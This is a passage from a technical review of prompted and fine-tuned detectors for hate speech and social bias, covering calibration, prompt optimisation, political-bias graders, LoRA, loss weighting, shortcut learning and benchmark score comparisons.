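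Some of these false alarms may be correct. The dataset counts the comment "I hope you have no children in school" as harmless, but many readers would take it as an insult. When a dataset's annotators mostly looked for open abuse, a model that detects implied hostility will appear to flag too many comments.

The problem remains difficult even for a much newer model. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, had native speakers label a representative sample of 540,000 tweets from a single day in 2022. Only 0.29% were hateful. They gave GPT-5.1 a definition that covered "subtle or implicit negativity" and told it to pass posts that were merely offensive, political or profane. It caught a large share of the hateful tweets, but only a very small share of those it flagged were hateful.

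Hate this rare drags down any detector's precision, so this doesn't mean that GPT-5.1 over-flags the way Llama-2 did. A detector that caught 90% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged only 1% of the rest would have a precision of 21%. The existing classifiers in Tonneau and colleagues' study, including the commercial service Perspective API, had the same difficulty. They had one practical advantage over GPT-5.1, which was that they gave each tweet a score instead of only a yes or no. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% by score, so human moderators could start there.

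Newer models can underestimate bias as well as over-flag it. In Wessel and colleagues' study, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated news articles as less biased than people did. The direction of the error depends on the model, the kind of text and the prompt, so a team has to measure it on its own material.

### Unreliable confidence

A detector with reliable confidence scores could send doubtful cases to a person. Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of getting a score from a prompted model: asking for a percentage, running the text several times with different prompts or examples and counting how often the verdicts agreed, and reading off the probability the model assigned to the word it gave as its answer.

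One measure of each method was AUROC, which here is the chance that a correct verdict gets a higher confidence score than a wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. On the Implicit Hate Corpus, the percentages the models stated scored 0.50 to 0.58, and their word probabilities scored 0.64 to 0.67. GPT-3.5's word probabilities reached 0.96 on ToxiGen, but the model made few mistakes on that dataset, so there was less need for confidence scores to flag them.

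Each method's confidence scores stayed within a narrow range, however difficult the dataset was. Llama-2's stated percentages clustered between 70% and 80%. This may be partly because the model imitated the six examples in its prompt, which carried confidence figures of 60%, 70% and 90%, averaging 73%. Agreement between repeated runs was usually above 90%, even on the Implicit Hate Corpus, where many verdicts were wrong, since a model can misread a post the same way every time.

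### Letting a program write the prompt

Since small changes in a prompt can matter so much, researchers have automated the search for a good one. *A Large-Scale Dataset and Citation Intent Classification in Turkish with LLMs* (2025), which deals with a different classification task, states the goal as a formula:

P* = argmax S(P, D), over all candidate prompts P

Here D is a set of labelled validation texts and S is a score such as accuracy, so P* is the prompt that scores best on those texts. Optimisers differ in how they find candidate prompts. According to *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), MIPROv2 rewrites the instructions and selects the examples together, using a statistical model to predict which combinations are worth trying. GEPA evolves the instructions through repeated reflection and rewriting.

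Researchers have begun to apply prompt optimisation to hate speech and toxicity detection. *GAAPO* (2025) started with a short question about whether a message from the ETHOS hate speech dataset was hateful. Its genetic algorithm produced a prompt that told the model to act as a team of experts, in which a "problem solver" decides after a "critic" has analysed the message. *Grammar-Guided Evolutionary Search for Discrete Prompt Optimisation* (2025) also used ETHOS. *Robust Persona-Aware Toxicity Detection with Prompt Optimization and Learned Ensembling* (2026) optimised a separate prompt for each type of reader whose view the model was to adopt. GPT-4o critiqued and rewrote the prompts, and the process used 100 labelled texts for training and 100 for validation.

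A validation set of that size can't separate good prompts from lucky ones. If a prompt's true accuracy is 75%, its measured accuracy on 100 texts has a standard error of about 4 points. An optimiser that tries dozens of prompts and keeps the highest scorer will tend to pick one whose score was inflated by chance, so the team needs a fresh test set to measure its true accuracy. The choice of S also matters, because a prompt chosen for its accuracy on a sample that is half hate speech may raise far too many false alarms on a platform where hate is rare. ETHOS covers hate speech in general, so even a clear gain on it wouldn't show that optimisation helps with implied stereotypes.

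### Graders at OpenAI and Anthropic

AI companies use prompted detectors, called graders, to check their own chatbots for political bias. A grader receives a chatbot's answer and a rubric, which is a written list of what to look for.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, with five on each of 100 topics, ranging from charged liberal to charged conservative wording. The grader, GPT-5 thinking, checks each answer for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's slant, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully than another, and refusing to answer without good reason. It gives an overall score from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than OpenAI's earlier models.

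OpenAI validated the grader against its own reference answers, written as examples of objectivity. Even these scored above zero for bias, which OpenAI attributes to a strict rubric. OpenAI doesn't report how often the grader agrees with human raters, and the grader, GPT-5 thinking, was also one of the models tested. OpenAI also ran the grader on real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of answers show signs of political bias. Few users ask politically slanted questions, so this figure is weak evidence of how ChatGPT handles them, and it excludes any bias the grader missed.

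*Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a grader that compares a chatbot's answers to two requests on the same topic from opposite political sides, such as requests about Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. An essay for one side may look fine on its own but be much weaker than the essay for the other side, and pairing the answers gives the grader the context to detect the difference. The test has 1,350 pairs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the main grader.

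In Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the grader chooses between "Response A is better", "Response B is better" and "similarly helpful". A pair counts as even-handed if the grader assigns "similarly helpful" a probability above 0.5. Separate prompts check for refusals and for whether an answer acknowledges opposing views. Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed on 97% of pairs, Grok 4 on 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 on 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 94%, GPT-5 on 89% and Llama 4 on 66%.

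Anthropic did more than OpenAI to show that its results don't depend on one grader. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, using the same rubric, agreed on 92% of a sample of pairs. But most pairs are even-handed, which makes chance agreement likely, and Cohen's kappa, another measure that corrects for chance, was only 0.55. In a similar test with human graders, agreement was 85%, and Anthropic concludes that models are more consistent raters than people. Wessel and colleagues' results suggest, however, that raters can agree with each other and still be wrong.

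The two graders, GPT-5 and Claude, disagreed most when grading Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair as even-handed when one answer only said the issue was complex and didn't do what the user had asked. It also accepted some pairs in which both answers were helpful but one argued its case much better. Claude marked these pairs as uneven. Anthropic suggests that the two models weighted parts of the rubric differently. Explicit rules for evasive answers and unequal arguments might have prevented this.

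## How fine-tuning builds a specialised detector

Fine-tuning a detector takes only a few steps, but choices within them can matter as much as the choice of model.

### A training run, step by step

In a typical example, Fahs and colleagues used about 2,660 sentences from BABE for training, about 300 for validation and 740 for the final test, with the same proportion of biased sentences in each part. If the test sentences resemble the training sentences too closely, a model can score well by memorising. Majumdar and colleagues, who pooled twelve datasets, therefore deleted 3,657 texts from their test set that had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with some training text.

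An encoder first splits a sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and puts a marker in front. It represents each token as a vector, with 768 numbers in a model the size of RoBERTa-base. Each layer of the encoder updates every vector using the vectors of the other tokens, so "caved" ends up with a different vector in "the mayor caved in" than in "the roof caved in". The marker's final vector, h, serves as a summary of the sentence. The classifier turns it into a probability p that the sentence is biased:

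p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

Here w is a list of 768 weights, b is a single number, and σ converts any score to a number between 0 and 1. The classifier starts with random weights, so its first predictions are guesses.

The loss measures how wrong the predictions are. For a yes-or-no detector it is usually cross-entropy:

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)]

N is the number of sentences, and yᵢ is 1 if the annotators labelled sentence i biased and 0 if they didn't, so only one of the two terms counts for each sentence. A biased sentence has a loss of 0.11 if its predicted probability of being biased is 0.9, 1.20 if it is 0.3, and 4.61 if it is 0.01.

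After each batch of 32 sentences, the training program calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. The slope of the loss with respect to the raw score w · h + b is p − y, and a negative slope means that training raises the score. For a biased sentence (y = 1), the slope is −0.7 if the model assigns a probability of 0.3, but only −0.05 if it assigns 0.95. The sentences that the model gets wrong therefore tend to change the weights most, including sentences that the annotators mislabelled.

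That is one reason to stop before the model fits every label. The loss on the training sentences usually keeps falling with each pass, but the model eventually starts memorising them and gets worse on others. Fahs and colleagues measured macro-F1 on the validation sentences and stopped training after three passes without improvement. They kept the checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) with the highest validation score and ran it once on the test sentences. Choosing the checkpoint by its test score would inflate the result, just as an optimiser inflates a prompt's score by keeping the best of many prompts.

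### Weighting the loss

Plain cross-entropy counts every error equally, so a model can reach a low loss while it ignores a rare category. Majumdar and colleagues' detectors have nine outputs, one for each characteristic that a text might target, and some characteristics are much rarer in the data than others. They therefore tried a weighted loss:

L = −(1/9N) Σᵢ Σₘ wᵢ [αₘ yᵢₘ log pᵢₘ + (1 − yᵢₘ) log(1 − pᵢₘ)]

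Here yᵢₘ is 1 if text i targets characteristic m. The weight αₘ balances the characteristics against each other, and wᵢ compensates for the unequal numbers of biased and unbiased texts. Suppose a text targets disabled people and the model gives that target a probability of 0.3. With both weights at 1, the miss adds 1.20 to the loss, as before. Raising α to 4 increases that to 4.82. The loss from a false alarm stays the same because α doesn't apply to it.

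This imbalance makes the model more likely to flag texts. Suppose that, among texts of a certain kind, a share q targets the group. Without weights, the prediction with the lowest average loss is q. With weights, it is αq / (αq + 1 − q). If α is 4, this exceeds 0.5 when q exceeds 0.2, so even a perfectly trained model would flag texts that are almost 80% likely to be harmless.

Majumdar and colleagues trained six models with and without the weights, and the error rates moved in the expected directions.

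| Model | Misses, unweighted | Misses, weighted | False alarms, unweighted | False alarms, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 9.7% | 3.3% | 22.1% | 32.5% |
| DeBERTa-v2-XL | 7.5% | 4.7% | 20.3% | 22.5% |
| GPT-2-large | 11.0% | 2.9% | 29.5% | 55.0% |

Weighting raised the F1 for biased texts for all six models, even GPT-2-large, which then wrongly flagged over half of the unbiased texts. These false positives have little effect on F1 because most texts in the collection are biased. On a platform where 4% of posts are biased, weighting would lower RoBERTa-large's precision from about 15% to 11%.

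A team can make a similar trade after training by lowering the probability threshold for flagging a text, and can adjust it whenever prevalence changes. Weighting may still help the model learn the rare categories. With weighting, the average F1 over the nine characteristics rose by up to 3 points for five of the six models but fell by 4 points for DeBERTa-v3-large.

### Low-rank adaptation

Full fine-tuning adjusts all 125 million weights of RoBERTa-base, and the usual training program stores two extra numbers for each weight it adjusts. With a model of 7 billion weights, this takes more memory than most research teams have. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids the problem by freezing each large weight matrix W and adding the product of two thin matrices:

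W′ = W + (s/r) BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r is the rank, and s is a fixed scaling factor. Training changes only A and B. A 768 by 768 matrix in RoBERTa-base holds 589,824 weights. At Fahs and colleagues' rank of 32, A and B hold 24,576 each, for a total of 49,152, or about 8% as many. The rank limits the change, since BA can alter the matrix's output along only 32 directions out of 768. B normally starts at zero, so the model begins training unchanged. After training, the engineer can add the scaled product to W, and the detector runs as fast as the original model.

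Fahs and colleagues used a variant called QLoRA, which also stores the frozen weights in 4 bits each. A model with 7 billion weights then takes up about 3.5 gigabytes, compared with 14 at the more common 16 bits.

LoRA reduces the resources needed for training but adds settings that can be poorly chosen. Fahs and colleagues used one learning rate for every model, lower than is typical for LoRA, and suspect that it left DeBERTa-v3-large undertrained. That model came last on BABE with a macro-F1 of 0.75. In Majumdar and colleagues' tests on different data, it slightly outscored RoBERTa-large at separating biased from unbiased texts. A ranking based on a single training setup may therefore reflect the setup more than the models.

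### Encoders, embedding models and generative models

Small encoders are the usual starting point. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection* that RoBERTa-base took about four minutes to train on 1,933 BABE sentences with one GPU, and RoBERTa-large about ten. A team can therefore try several settings and random seeds quickly. Encoders suit large volumes of short texts that need a fixed set of labels.

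An embedding model also turns a text into a vector, but it is usually larger, and its developers have trained it further on pairs of texts. This training pulls the vectors of related texts together and pushes those of unrelated texts apart, even when the texts look alike. This should help with implicit hate, which often uses the same words as harmless posts.

A generative model normally predicts the next word. To turn one into a detector, an engineer replaces that output with a classifier. Each token's vector can reflect only that token and the ones before it, so Majumdar and colleagues classify the last token's vector, which reflects the whole text. Others classify the average of all the tokens' vectors.

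Cheremetiev and colleagues compared all three types on the Implicit Hate Corpus. For the embedding models, they also tried training only the classifier.

| Model | Type | Weights | Macro-F1, classifier only | Macro-F1, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTweet | Small encoder | – | – | 77.1 |
| E5 | Embedding | 0.56 billion | 72.8 | 79.6 |
| Stella | Embedding | 1.5 billion | 79.2 | 79.7 |
| Jasper | Embedding | 2 billion | 78.3 | 81.7 |
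| NV-Embed | Embedding | 7 billion | 79.8 | 81.2 |
| Llama3-8B | Generative | 8 billion | – | 78.4 |
| Gemma-7B | Generative | 7 billion | – | 77.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | Generative | 8 billion | – | 77.0 |

The embedding models did best, and their lead was larger on datasets they weren't trained on. Their extra training on pairs of texts may explain this. Size alone doesn't, because NV-Embed started out as Mistral 7B, a generative model about as large as those that did worse. But Cheremetiev and colleagues trained the generative models at a learning rate 30 times that of most of the embedding models, which may account for part of the gap. They also gave BERTweet the emotions in each tweet and background information Llama 2 had written about it, which added less than a point.

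Training only the classifier on NV-Embed's frozen vectors worked better than fine-tuning BERTweet. Because the vectors are frozen, a team with several labelling schemes can compute them once and train a small classifier for each scheme.

Tomar, Murthy and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Stereotype Detection as a Catalyst for Enhanced Bias Detection*, also found that generative models scored lower than RoBERTa-large on BABE. RoBERTa-large reached a macro-F1 of 0.86, while Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, trained with QLoRA, reached 0.74 to 0.76. Training the models to recognise stereotypes from StereoSet at the same time raised the three generative models' scores to between 0.84 and 0.85, and RoBERTa-large's to 0.87.

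Tomar and colleagues attribute such gains to the close relationship between stereotypes and bias. To check this, they trained encoders on another bias dataset, ToxicBias, along with a second task, either detecting stereotypes or classifying the sentiment of film reviews. RoBERTa-large scored 0.62 when trained on bias alone, 0.64 with sentiment and 0.65 with stereotypes, so some of the benefit came from extra training of any kind. They didn't run this check for the generative models on BABE, where a gain of about 10 points could mean that BABE alone gave those models too little training. On their own dataset, Gemma-7B and RoBERTa-large both scored 0.74 for bias without the second task.

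These results give little reason to fine-tune a generative model of this size to label single sentences. Fine-tuning one makes more sense when the detector must read longer input, as in Zhan and colleagues' Reddit study. A generative model can also write out its reasons if the engineer keeps its original output layer.

### Why BABE scores range from 0.80 to 0.93

BABE is small, so researchers first tried to improve their detectors by training them on other material before BABE. Spinde and colleagues used news headlines labelled automatically by the outlet's political leaning. Krieger and colleagues built DA-RoBERTa by training on Wikipedia sentences and their neutralised versions.

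In *MAGPIE*, Horych, Wessel and colleagues (2024) trained a RoBERTa encoder on 59 tasks related to bias, with 1.2 million labelled sentences in all. The tasks shared the encoder, but each had its own classifier. Every update drew equally on each task so that large datasets wouldn't dominate, and the training method reduced conflicts between tasks that pushed the same weights in opposite directions. Sentiment and emotion tasks were especially helpful, and using more tasks gave the best results. After fine-tuning on BABE, MAGPIE beat the previous best score by a relative 3.3%, using 15% of the fine-tuning steps that single-task training needed.

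More recent systems skip the extra training. *To Bias or Not to Bias* (Ghosh, Mosharafa and Groh, 2025) reports the highest score, using RoBERTa-base fine-tuned directly on BABE.

| System | Training before BABE | Macro-F1 on BABE |
|---|---|---|
| Spinde and colleagues | Headlines labelled by outlet | 0.80 |
| DA-RoBERTa | Wikipedia sentences | 0.81 |
| MAGPIE | 59 related tasks | 0.84 |
| Chen and colleagues, RoBERTa-base | None | 0.84 |
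| Fahs and colleagues, RoBERTa-base with QLoRA | None | 0.85 |
| Tomar and colleagues, RoBERTa-large | None | 0.86 |
| Ghosh and colleagues, RoBERTa-base | None | 0.93 |

Small differences in this table mean little. A score near 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.013 on Fahs and colleagues' 740 test sentences, and about 0.018 on Chen and colleagues' roughly 414. The evaluation protocols also differ. DA-RoBERTa scored 0.81 originally and 0.84 when Ghosh and colleagues retested it. MAGPIE improved on earlier scores, but ordinary fine-tuning has since matched it.

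The 0.93 is too far above the rest for chance to explain. Ghosh and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation, which splits a dataset into five parts and tests on each in turn, normally after training a new model on the other four. Ghosh and colleagues write that they fine-tuned their model on the full BABE dataset but don't say they retrained it for each part. If they didn't, many of the test sentences were also in the model's training data. Their statistical tests against DA-RoBERTa were highly significant but wouldn't detect this problem.

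A later result supports this suspicion. Ghosh (2025), in *Explaining News Bias Detection*, ran the published model on a test split of 1,000 BABE sentences and reported a macro-F1 of 0.85. If the model had trained on the remaining 3,100 or so sentences and scored 0.95 on them, its average over the whole dataset would be about 0.93. The training recipe is unlikely to explain the higher score, because it used the same learning rate and batch size as Fahs and colleagues. They trained only the thin LoRA matrices, but that is also unlikely to explain the gap, because Chen and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base without LoRA and reached 0.84. About 0.85 is therefore the safer estimate of a fine-tuned RoBERTa's performance on BABE.

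### Shortcut learning

A model can reach 0.85 by relying on features that have nothing to do with bias, because training reinforces any feature that predicts the labels. This is called shortcut learning when the feature works in the classifier's dataset but not elsewhere. For example, if most of the training texts that mention Muslims are hostile, the classifier learns to treat the word "Muslims" as evidence of hostility.

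Mixing datasets can create another shortcut. Majumdar and colleagues took only biased texts from SBIC, the Implicit Hate Corpus and CrowS-Pairs, so a model could learn to recognise the style of these sources and flag everything written in it. DeBERTa-v2-XL's F1 was between 97 and nearly 100 on the three, compared with 85 on RedditBias, which supplied both biased and unbiased comments. The model may not have taken the shortcut, but a detector that flagged every text would have scored 100 on those three sources. The collection also includes unbiased texts that mention minorities, which makes it harder for a model to rely on identity words alone.

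Contrast examples test for a shortcut by changing one thing at a time. Some keep most of the words but change the correct answer. "The new surveyor is a woman, so we had one of the men check her measurements" is biased, but "The new surveyor is a woman, and one of the men asked her to check his measurements" isn't. A classifier that relies on the words "woman", "men" and "measurements" will flag both.

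Other contrast examples change the group but not the correct answer. Cheremetiev and colleagues tested their NV-Embed detector on an insult calling a group's members stupid, changing only the group. The predicted probability of hate was 0.69 for Jews, 0.68 for Muslims, 0.65 for Black people, 0.55 for gay people and 0.53 for white people. These results show that the group's name can affect the prediction, but the researchers tried too few sentences to show how often it changes the verdict.

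Contrast examples can also go into the training data. Annotators for DynaHate, a dataset of about 41,000 posts, wrote posts to fool a RoBERTa detector, sometimes by making a small edit that reversed the correct label. The posts that fooled it were added to the training set. When two posts share nearly all their words but have opposite labels, the shared words no longer help the model predict the label.

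Attribution methods estimate how much each word contributed to a verdict. Ghosh and colleagues looked at attention, the weights an encoder uses to combine information from different tokens, and gave two examples of sentences that DA-RoBERTa got wrong. One was a neutral statement that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had embraced the term "Democratic socialism". DA-RoBERTa gave the political term a lot of attention and flagged the sentence as biased, while their own model gave more attention to "has embraced" and classified it as neutral. They concluded that their model is not overly sensitive to political words.

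Two sentences are weak evidence, and attention is an unreliable guide. BABE's expert annotators marked the words that made each sentence biased, so Chen and colleagues could check whether attention picks out the same words. They measured this with AUROC, here the chance that a marked word ranks above an unmarked one. For four ordinarily trained models, attention in the last layer scored between 0.47 and 0.55, about the same as guessing. Weighting attention by its effect on the prediction raised the scores to between 0.58 and 0.69.

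SHAP, the method in Ghosh's later study, measures how the prediction changes when words are hidden. Suppose a model gives a sentence with two loaded words a 0.9 probability of bias. The probability is 0.2 with both words hidden, 0.6 with only the first visible, and 0.3 with only the second visible. The first word adds 0.4 on its own and 0.6 when the second is visible, so its SHAP value is the average, 0.5. The second adds 0.1 on its own and 0.3 when the first is visible, so its value is 0.2. The two values add up to the full rise of 0.7. A typical BABE sentence has about 31 tokens, which can be hidden or visible in more than two billion combinations, so the software has to approximate.

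Ghosh used SHAP on the same two models and reached almost the opposite of the earlier conclusion. Both models relied heavily on emotional and judgmental words such as "dubious". "Antisemitic" also ranked high, although a neutral report of an attack on a synagogue might need the word. In the newer model, similar kinds of words led to both false alarms and correct flags, which suggests that it reacts to tone and takes little account of context. It wrongly flagged 37 sentences, compared with 12 for DA-RoBERTa.

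Ghosh gives false positive rates of 15.6% for the newer model and 5.7% for DA-RoBERTa, but these are shares of the sentences chosen for the SHAP analysis. Based on the study's precision, recall and accuracy, the newer model flagged about 8% of all unbiased sentences and DA-RoBERTa about 3%. The newer model also caught 80% of the biased sentences, compared with 70% for DA-RoBERTa, so its false positive rate may be higher partly because it flags sentences more readily.

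Because BABE's annotators marked the biased words, a team could try to train a model not to use the shortcut. Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss that penalised models for attending to the wrong words. RoBERTa-large's macro-F1 rose from 0.849 to 0.863, but the other three models got slightly worse, so the method is not reliable.

### How many labels a team needs

About two thousand good labels can be enough to train a detector of slanted wording in news sentences. Chen and colleagues reached 0.84 on BABE with 1,933 training sentences, and Fahs and colleagues reached 0.85 with about 2,660. A few hundred labels can be useful if the model has already learned a related task. Fahs and colleagues cite a study by Laurer and colleagues, who took a BERT model that could already judge whether one sentence follows from another and trained it on 100 to 2,500 political texts. It beat older kinds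 of classifier by 11 to 18 points on average.

More labelled texts don't guarantee a better detector. Cheremetiev and colleagues trained BERTweet on about 11,000 posts from the Implicit Hate Corpus, and it scored only 0.77. Tomar and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison, because three annotators labelled the same 5,012 sentences for both bias and stereotypes. RoBERTa-large, trained on about 3,600 of these sentences, scored 0.90 for stereotypes but only 0.74 for bias. The annotators had also agreed less about bias, with a kappa of 0.62 compared with 0.77 for stereotypes. When people apply a label inconsistently, clearer guidelines may improve a detector more than additional texts would.

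The number of biased examples matters as well as the total. If 4% of a platform's posts are biased, 2,000 randomly chosen posts will contain about 80 biased ones, spread over every target and kind of implication. Finding 1,000 biased posts would take about 25,000 labels. Teams often save effort by using keywords to search for likely candidates, or by having a large model produce the labels. Keyword searches can introduce the shortcuts described above, because the biased examples will then share the search terms.

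The test set needs labels too. With 80 biased posts, a measured false negative rate of 20% has a standard error of about 4.5 points, too large to tell whether a new version of the detector is slightly better than the old one. With 1,000 biased posts, the standard error falls to about 1.3 points.

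## Prompting and fine-tuning measured on the same data

Scores from separate studies are a poor basis for choosing between fine-tuning and prompting because the studies use different texts, labels and metrics. Majumdar and colleagues ran the largest direct comparison for social bias, testing both kinds of detector on the same texts, and fine-tuning performed better. Their best fine-tuned encoder reached an F1 of 93.8 for biased texts, compared with 88.8 for the best prompted model, which has over 40 times as many weights. The gap is real, although the choice of datasets inflates it and F1 understates it in one respect.

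### A benchmark made from twelve datasets

The benchmark contains 46,781 English texts from twelve existing datasets, including hate speech, stereotypes and sentences that link occupations to men or women. Labels show which of nine characteristics each text targets: gender, sexual orientation, disability, age, race, nationality, religion, socioeconomic status and physical appearance. A text that targets none of them counts as unbiased.

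The source datasets categorized prejudice against some groups differently. StereoSet, for instance, labels prejudice against Arabs as racial, while RedditBias labels it as religious. Majumdar and colleagues resolved such conflicts with fixed rules, which put Arabs under race and Jews under both race and religion. They used 53% of the texts for training and as a pool of examples for prompts. After they removed near-duplicates, roughly 18,000 texts remained for testing.

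The prompted models were four general models with 8 to 72 billion parameters and Llama Guard 3, a guardrail model with 8 billion. The prompt defined each of the nine kinds of bias, listed safe cases such as texts that criticise a stereotype, and asked for category codes with no explanation. It included zero, five or ten examples. The fine-tuned models were versions of RoBERTa, DeBERTa and GPT-2 with 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

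The table shows the prompted models given ten retrieved examples and four of the fine-tuned models trained with the weighted loss. Balanced accuracy, which Majumdar and colleagues don't report, is the average of the share of biased texts flagged and the share of unbiased texts not flagged.

| Detector | F1 | False positive rate | False negative rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B, prompted | 75.2 | 19% | 36% | 0.73 |
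| Llama-3.1-8B, prompted | 87.5 | 75% | 2% | 0.62 |
| GLM-4-9B, prompted | 87.0 | 78% | 2% | 0.60 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, prompted | 88.8 | 56% | 5% | 0.70 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B, prompted | 87.4 | 55% | 8% | 0.69 |
| GPT-2-large, fine-tuned | 89.8 | 55% | 3% | 0.71 |
| RoBERTa-base, fine-tuned | 92.0 | 33% | 5% | 0.81 |
| RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned | 93.0 | 33% | 3% | 0.82 |
| DeBERTa-v2-XL, fine-tuned | 93.8 | 23% | 5% | 0.86 |

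Llama-3.1-70B and DeBERTa-v2-XL missed about the same share of biased texts but differed in how many unbiased texts they flagged. That difference has little effect on F1 when most of the texts are biased.

### The score of a detector that flags everything

Majumdar and colleagues say that around 70% of their whole collection is biased, but they don't give the share for the test set. It follows from their published rates, though the calculation below isn't theirs. Let n be the false negative rate, f the false positive rate and r the number of unbiased texts for each biased one. Then

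F1 = 2(1 − n) / (2 − n + r f)

Llama-3.1-70B with ten examples has a false negative rate of 0.046, a false positive rate of 0.557 and an F1 of 0.888. Together, these figures imply about 0.35 unbiased items for every biased one, so the biased share of the test data is 1 / (1 + 0.35), or about 74%. The figures for DeBERTa-v2-XL give the same share.

A detector that flags every text has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the biased share, 0.74. Its F1 is therefore 2 × 0.74 / 1.74, or about 85 on a 100-point scale. Without examples, every prompted model scored below that. The four general models scored between 82.2 and 83.7, and Llama Guard scored 68.9. All five also stayed below 85 when given five or ten randomly chosen examples. With retrieved examples, the general models scored two to four points above 85.

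Llama-3.1-70B has a balanced accuracy of 0.70, well above the 0.50 from flagging every post. DeBERTa-v2-XL reaches 0.86, a much larger lead over Llama-3.1-70B than its five points in F1. In every thousand posts on a platform where 4% are biased, each detector would catch about 38 of the 40 biased ones, but Llama-3.1-70B would wrongly flag 535 harmless posts and DeBERTa-v2-XL 216.

Balanced accuracy also changes the ranking of the prompted models. Llama Guard scored highest of the five because it passed most of the harmless texts, even though it missed over a third of the biased ones. Majumdar and colleagues conclude that guardrail models are insufficient for detecting social bias, and Llama Guard would be a poor choice for an auditor who can't risk missing many biased texts. But a moderation team with limited time might prefer it to Llama-3.1-70B.

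The prompt may partly explain the high false positive rates. It lists nine kinds of bias before the safe category, then warns in capital letters against choosing "safe" if any other category applies. Retrieval may also have contributed, since most of the labelled texts are biased. With retrieval, Llama-3.1-70B's miss rate fell from 15% to 5%, while its false positive rate rose slightly, from 53% to 56%. Kim and Lee, by contrast, found that retrieved examples mainly reduced false positives on the Implicit Hate Corpus. Majumdar and colleagues tuned the learning rate of each fine-tuned model but report results for only one prompt, so a better prompt might have narrowed the gap.

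The models also had to name the targets of the bias. GLM-4-9B did this surprisingly well with ten examples, getting the full set of targets right for 78% of texts, compared with 83% for DeBERTa-v2-XL. But the published numbers are consistent only if this score excludes unbiased texts. Llama-3.1-8B scored under 5% without examples, yet the unbiased texts it correctly passed would have raised its score to at least about 8% if they had counted. GLM-4-9B's score therefore doesn't reflect the 78% of unbiased texts it wrongly flagged as biased.

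### Where the fine-tuned models gained most

The overall scores combine results on very different kinds of text. The first six rows of the table below are datasets built largely from sentence templates. BEC-Pro, WinoBias and Winogender pair occupations with words for men and women, and WinoQueer contains stereotypes about LGBTQ+ people. HateXplain, in the last row, consists of social media posts.

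| Dataset | F1, Llama-3.1-70B with ten examples | F1, fine-tuned DeBERTa-v2-XL |
|---|---|---|
| BEC-Pro | 91.5 | 100.0 |
| WinoBias, first type | 41.6 | 91.8 |
| WinoBias, second type | 49.6 | 99.0 |
| Winogender | 63.3 | 89.9 |
| BBQ | 73.7 | 94.7 |
| WinoQueer | 92.1 | 99.8 |
| RedditBias | 79.9 | 85.2 |
| StereoSet | 75.8 | 77.2 |
| ToxiGen | 82.2 | 82.8 |
| HateXplain | 91.5 | 91.2 |

DeBERTa-v2-XL led by 8 to 50 points on the templated datasets, which make up about 41% of the benchmark. Among the other four datasets, it was clearly ahead only on RedditBias.

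Templates make learning easy because the same sentence frame appears in the training and test sets with a different occupation or group. Removing near-duplicates helps only if the two versions are similar enough to exceed the threshold. Some labels also follow a rule few readers would guess. The prompt gives "The woman is cooking" as an example of gender bias and "The woman is physically strong" as an unbiased sentence. A fine-tuned model is trained on thousands of such labels, while a prompted model must infer from a few lines that an ordinary sentence about a woman in a typical role counts as biased.

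WinoQueer may be even easier. Shejole and Bhattacharyya point out that the counterpart to each of its stereotypes replaces the target group with an advantaged one. If those counterparts were the unbiased texts, a model could get a perfect score from the group's name alone, and fine-tuned GPT-2-XL did score 100. Such a model would wrongly label harmless posts that mention gay people as biased.

The table leaves out CrowS-Pairs, the Implicit Hate Corpus and SBIC, which make up a fifth of the benchmark but contribute only biased texts. Since false positives are impossible on these texts, F1 depends only on recall, and recall can be calculated from F1. Llama-3.1-70B caught 98% of the texts from the Implicit Hate Corpus, 96% from SBIC and 91% from CrowS-Pairs. DeBERTa-v2-XL caught 98%, 99% and 95%. The benchmark gives little sign that a large prompted model overlooks implicit hate, but it can't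 show how often either model mistakes harmless posts from the same sources for hate, which is the harder test.

Majumdar and colleagues don't publish false positive rates for each dataset, so the two methods may also differ in false positives on StereoSet, ToxiGen and HateXplain, where they nearly tie. But the large leads are mostly on artificial sentences, so a team screening real posts can expect a smaller gain than the overall result suggests.

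### The same models, prompted and fine-tuned

Comparing a 70-billion-parameter Llama with a small DeBERTa varies the model as well as the method. Shejole and Bhattacharyya kept the model families the same. Their dataset, StereoDetect, has 9,112 sentences in five classes: stereotypes, anti-stereotypes, other biased statements, neutral sentences that mention a group, and neutral sentences that don't.

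They define a stereotype as an overgeneralisation about a group that a society widely endorses, and an anti-stereotype as one that the society would never expect. In the dataset, "Producers are usually creepy in their interaction with coworkers" is a stereotype and "Producers are usually volunteers for the elderly" is an anti-stereotype. They rewrote sentences from StereoSet, took stereotypes from WinoQueer, and had GPT-4o write their opposites. For neutral sentences, they used facts from Wikipedia and false versions written by GPT-4o.

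The table gives macro-F1 over the five classes. The prompted models are the versions that their developers had trained to follow instructions.

| Model | No examples | Six examples | Chain of thought | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.92 |
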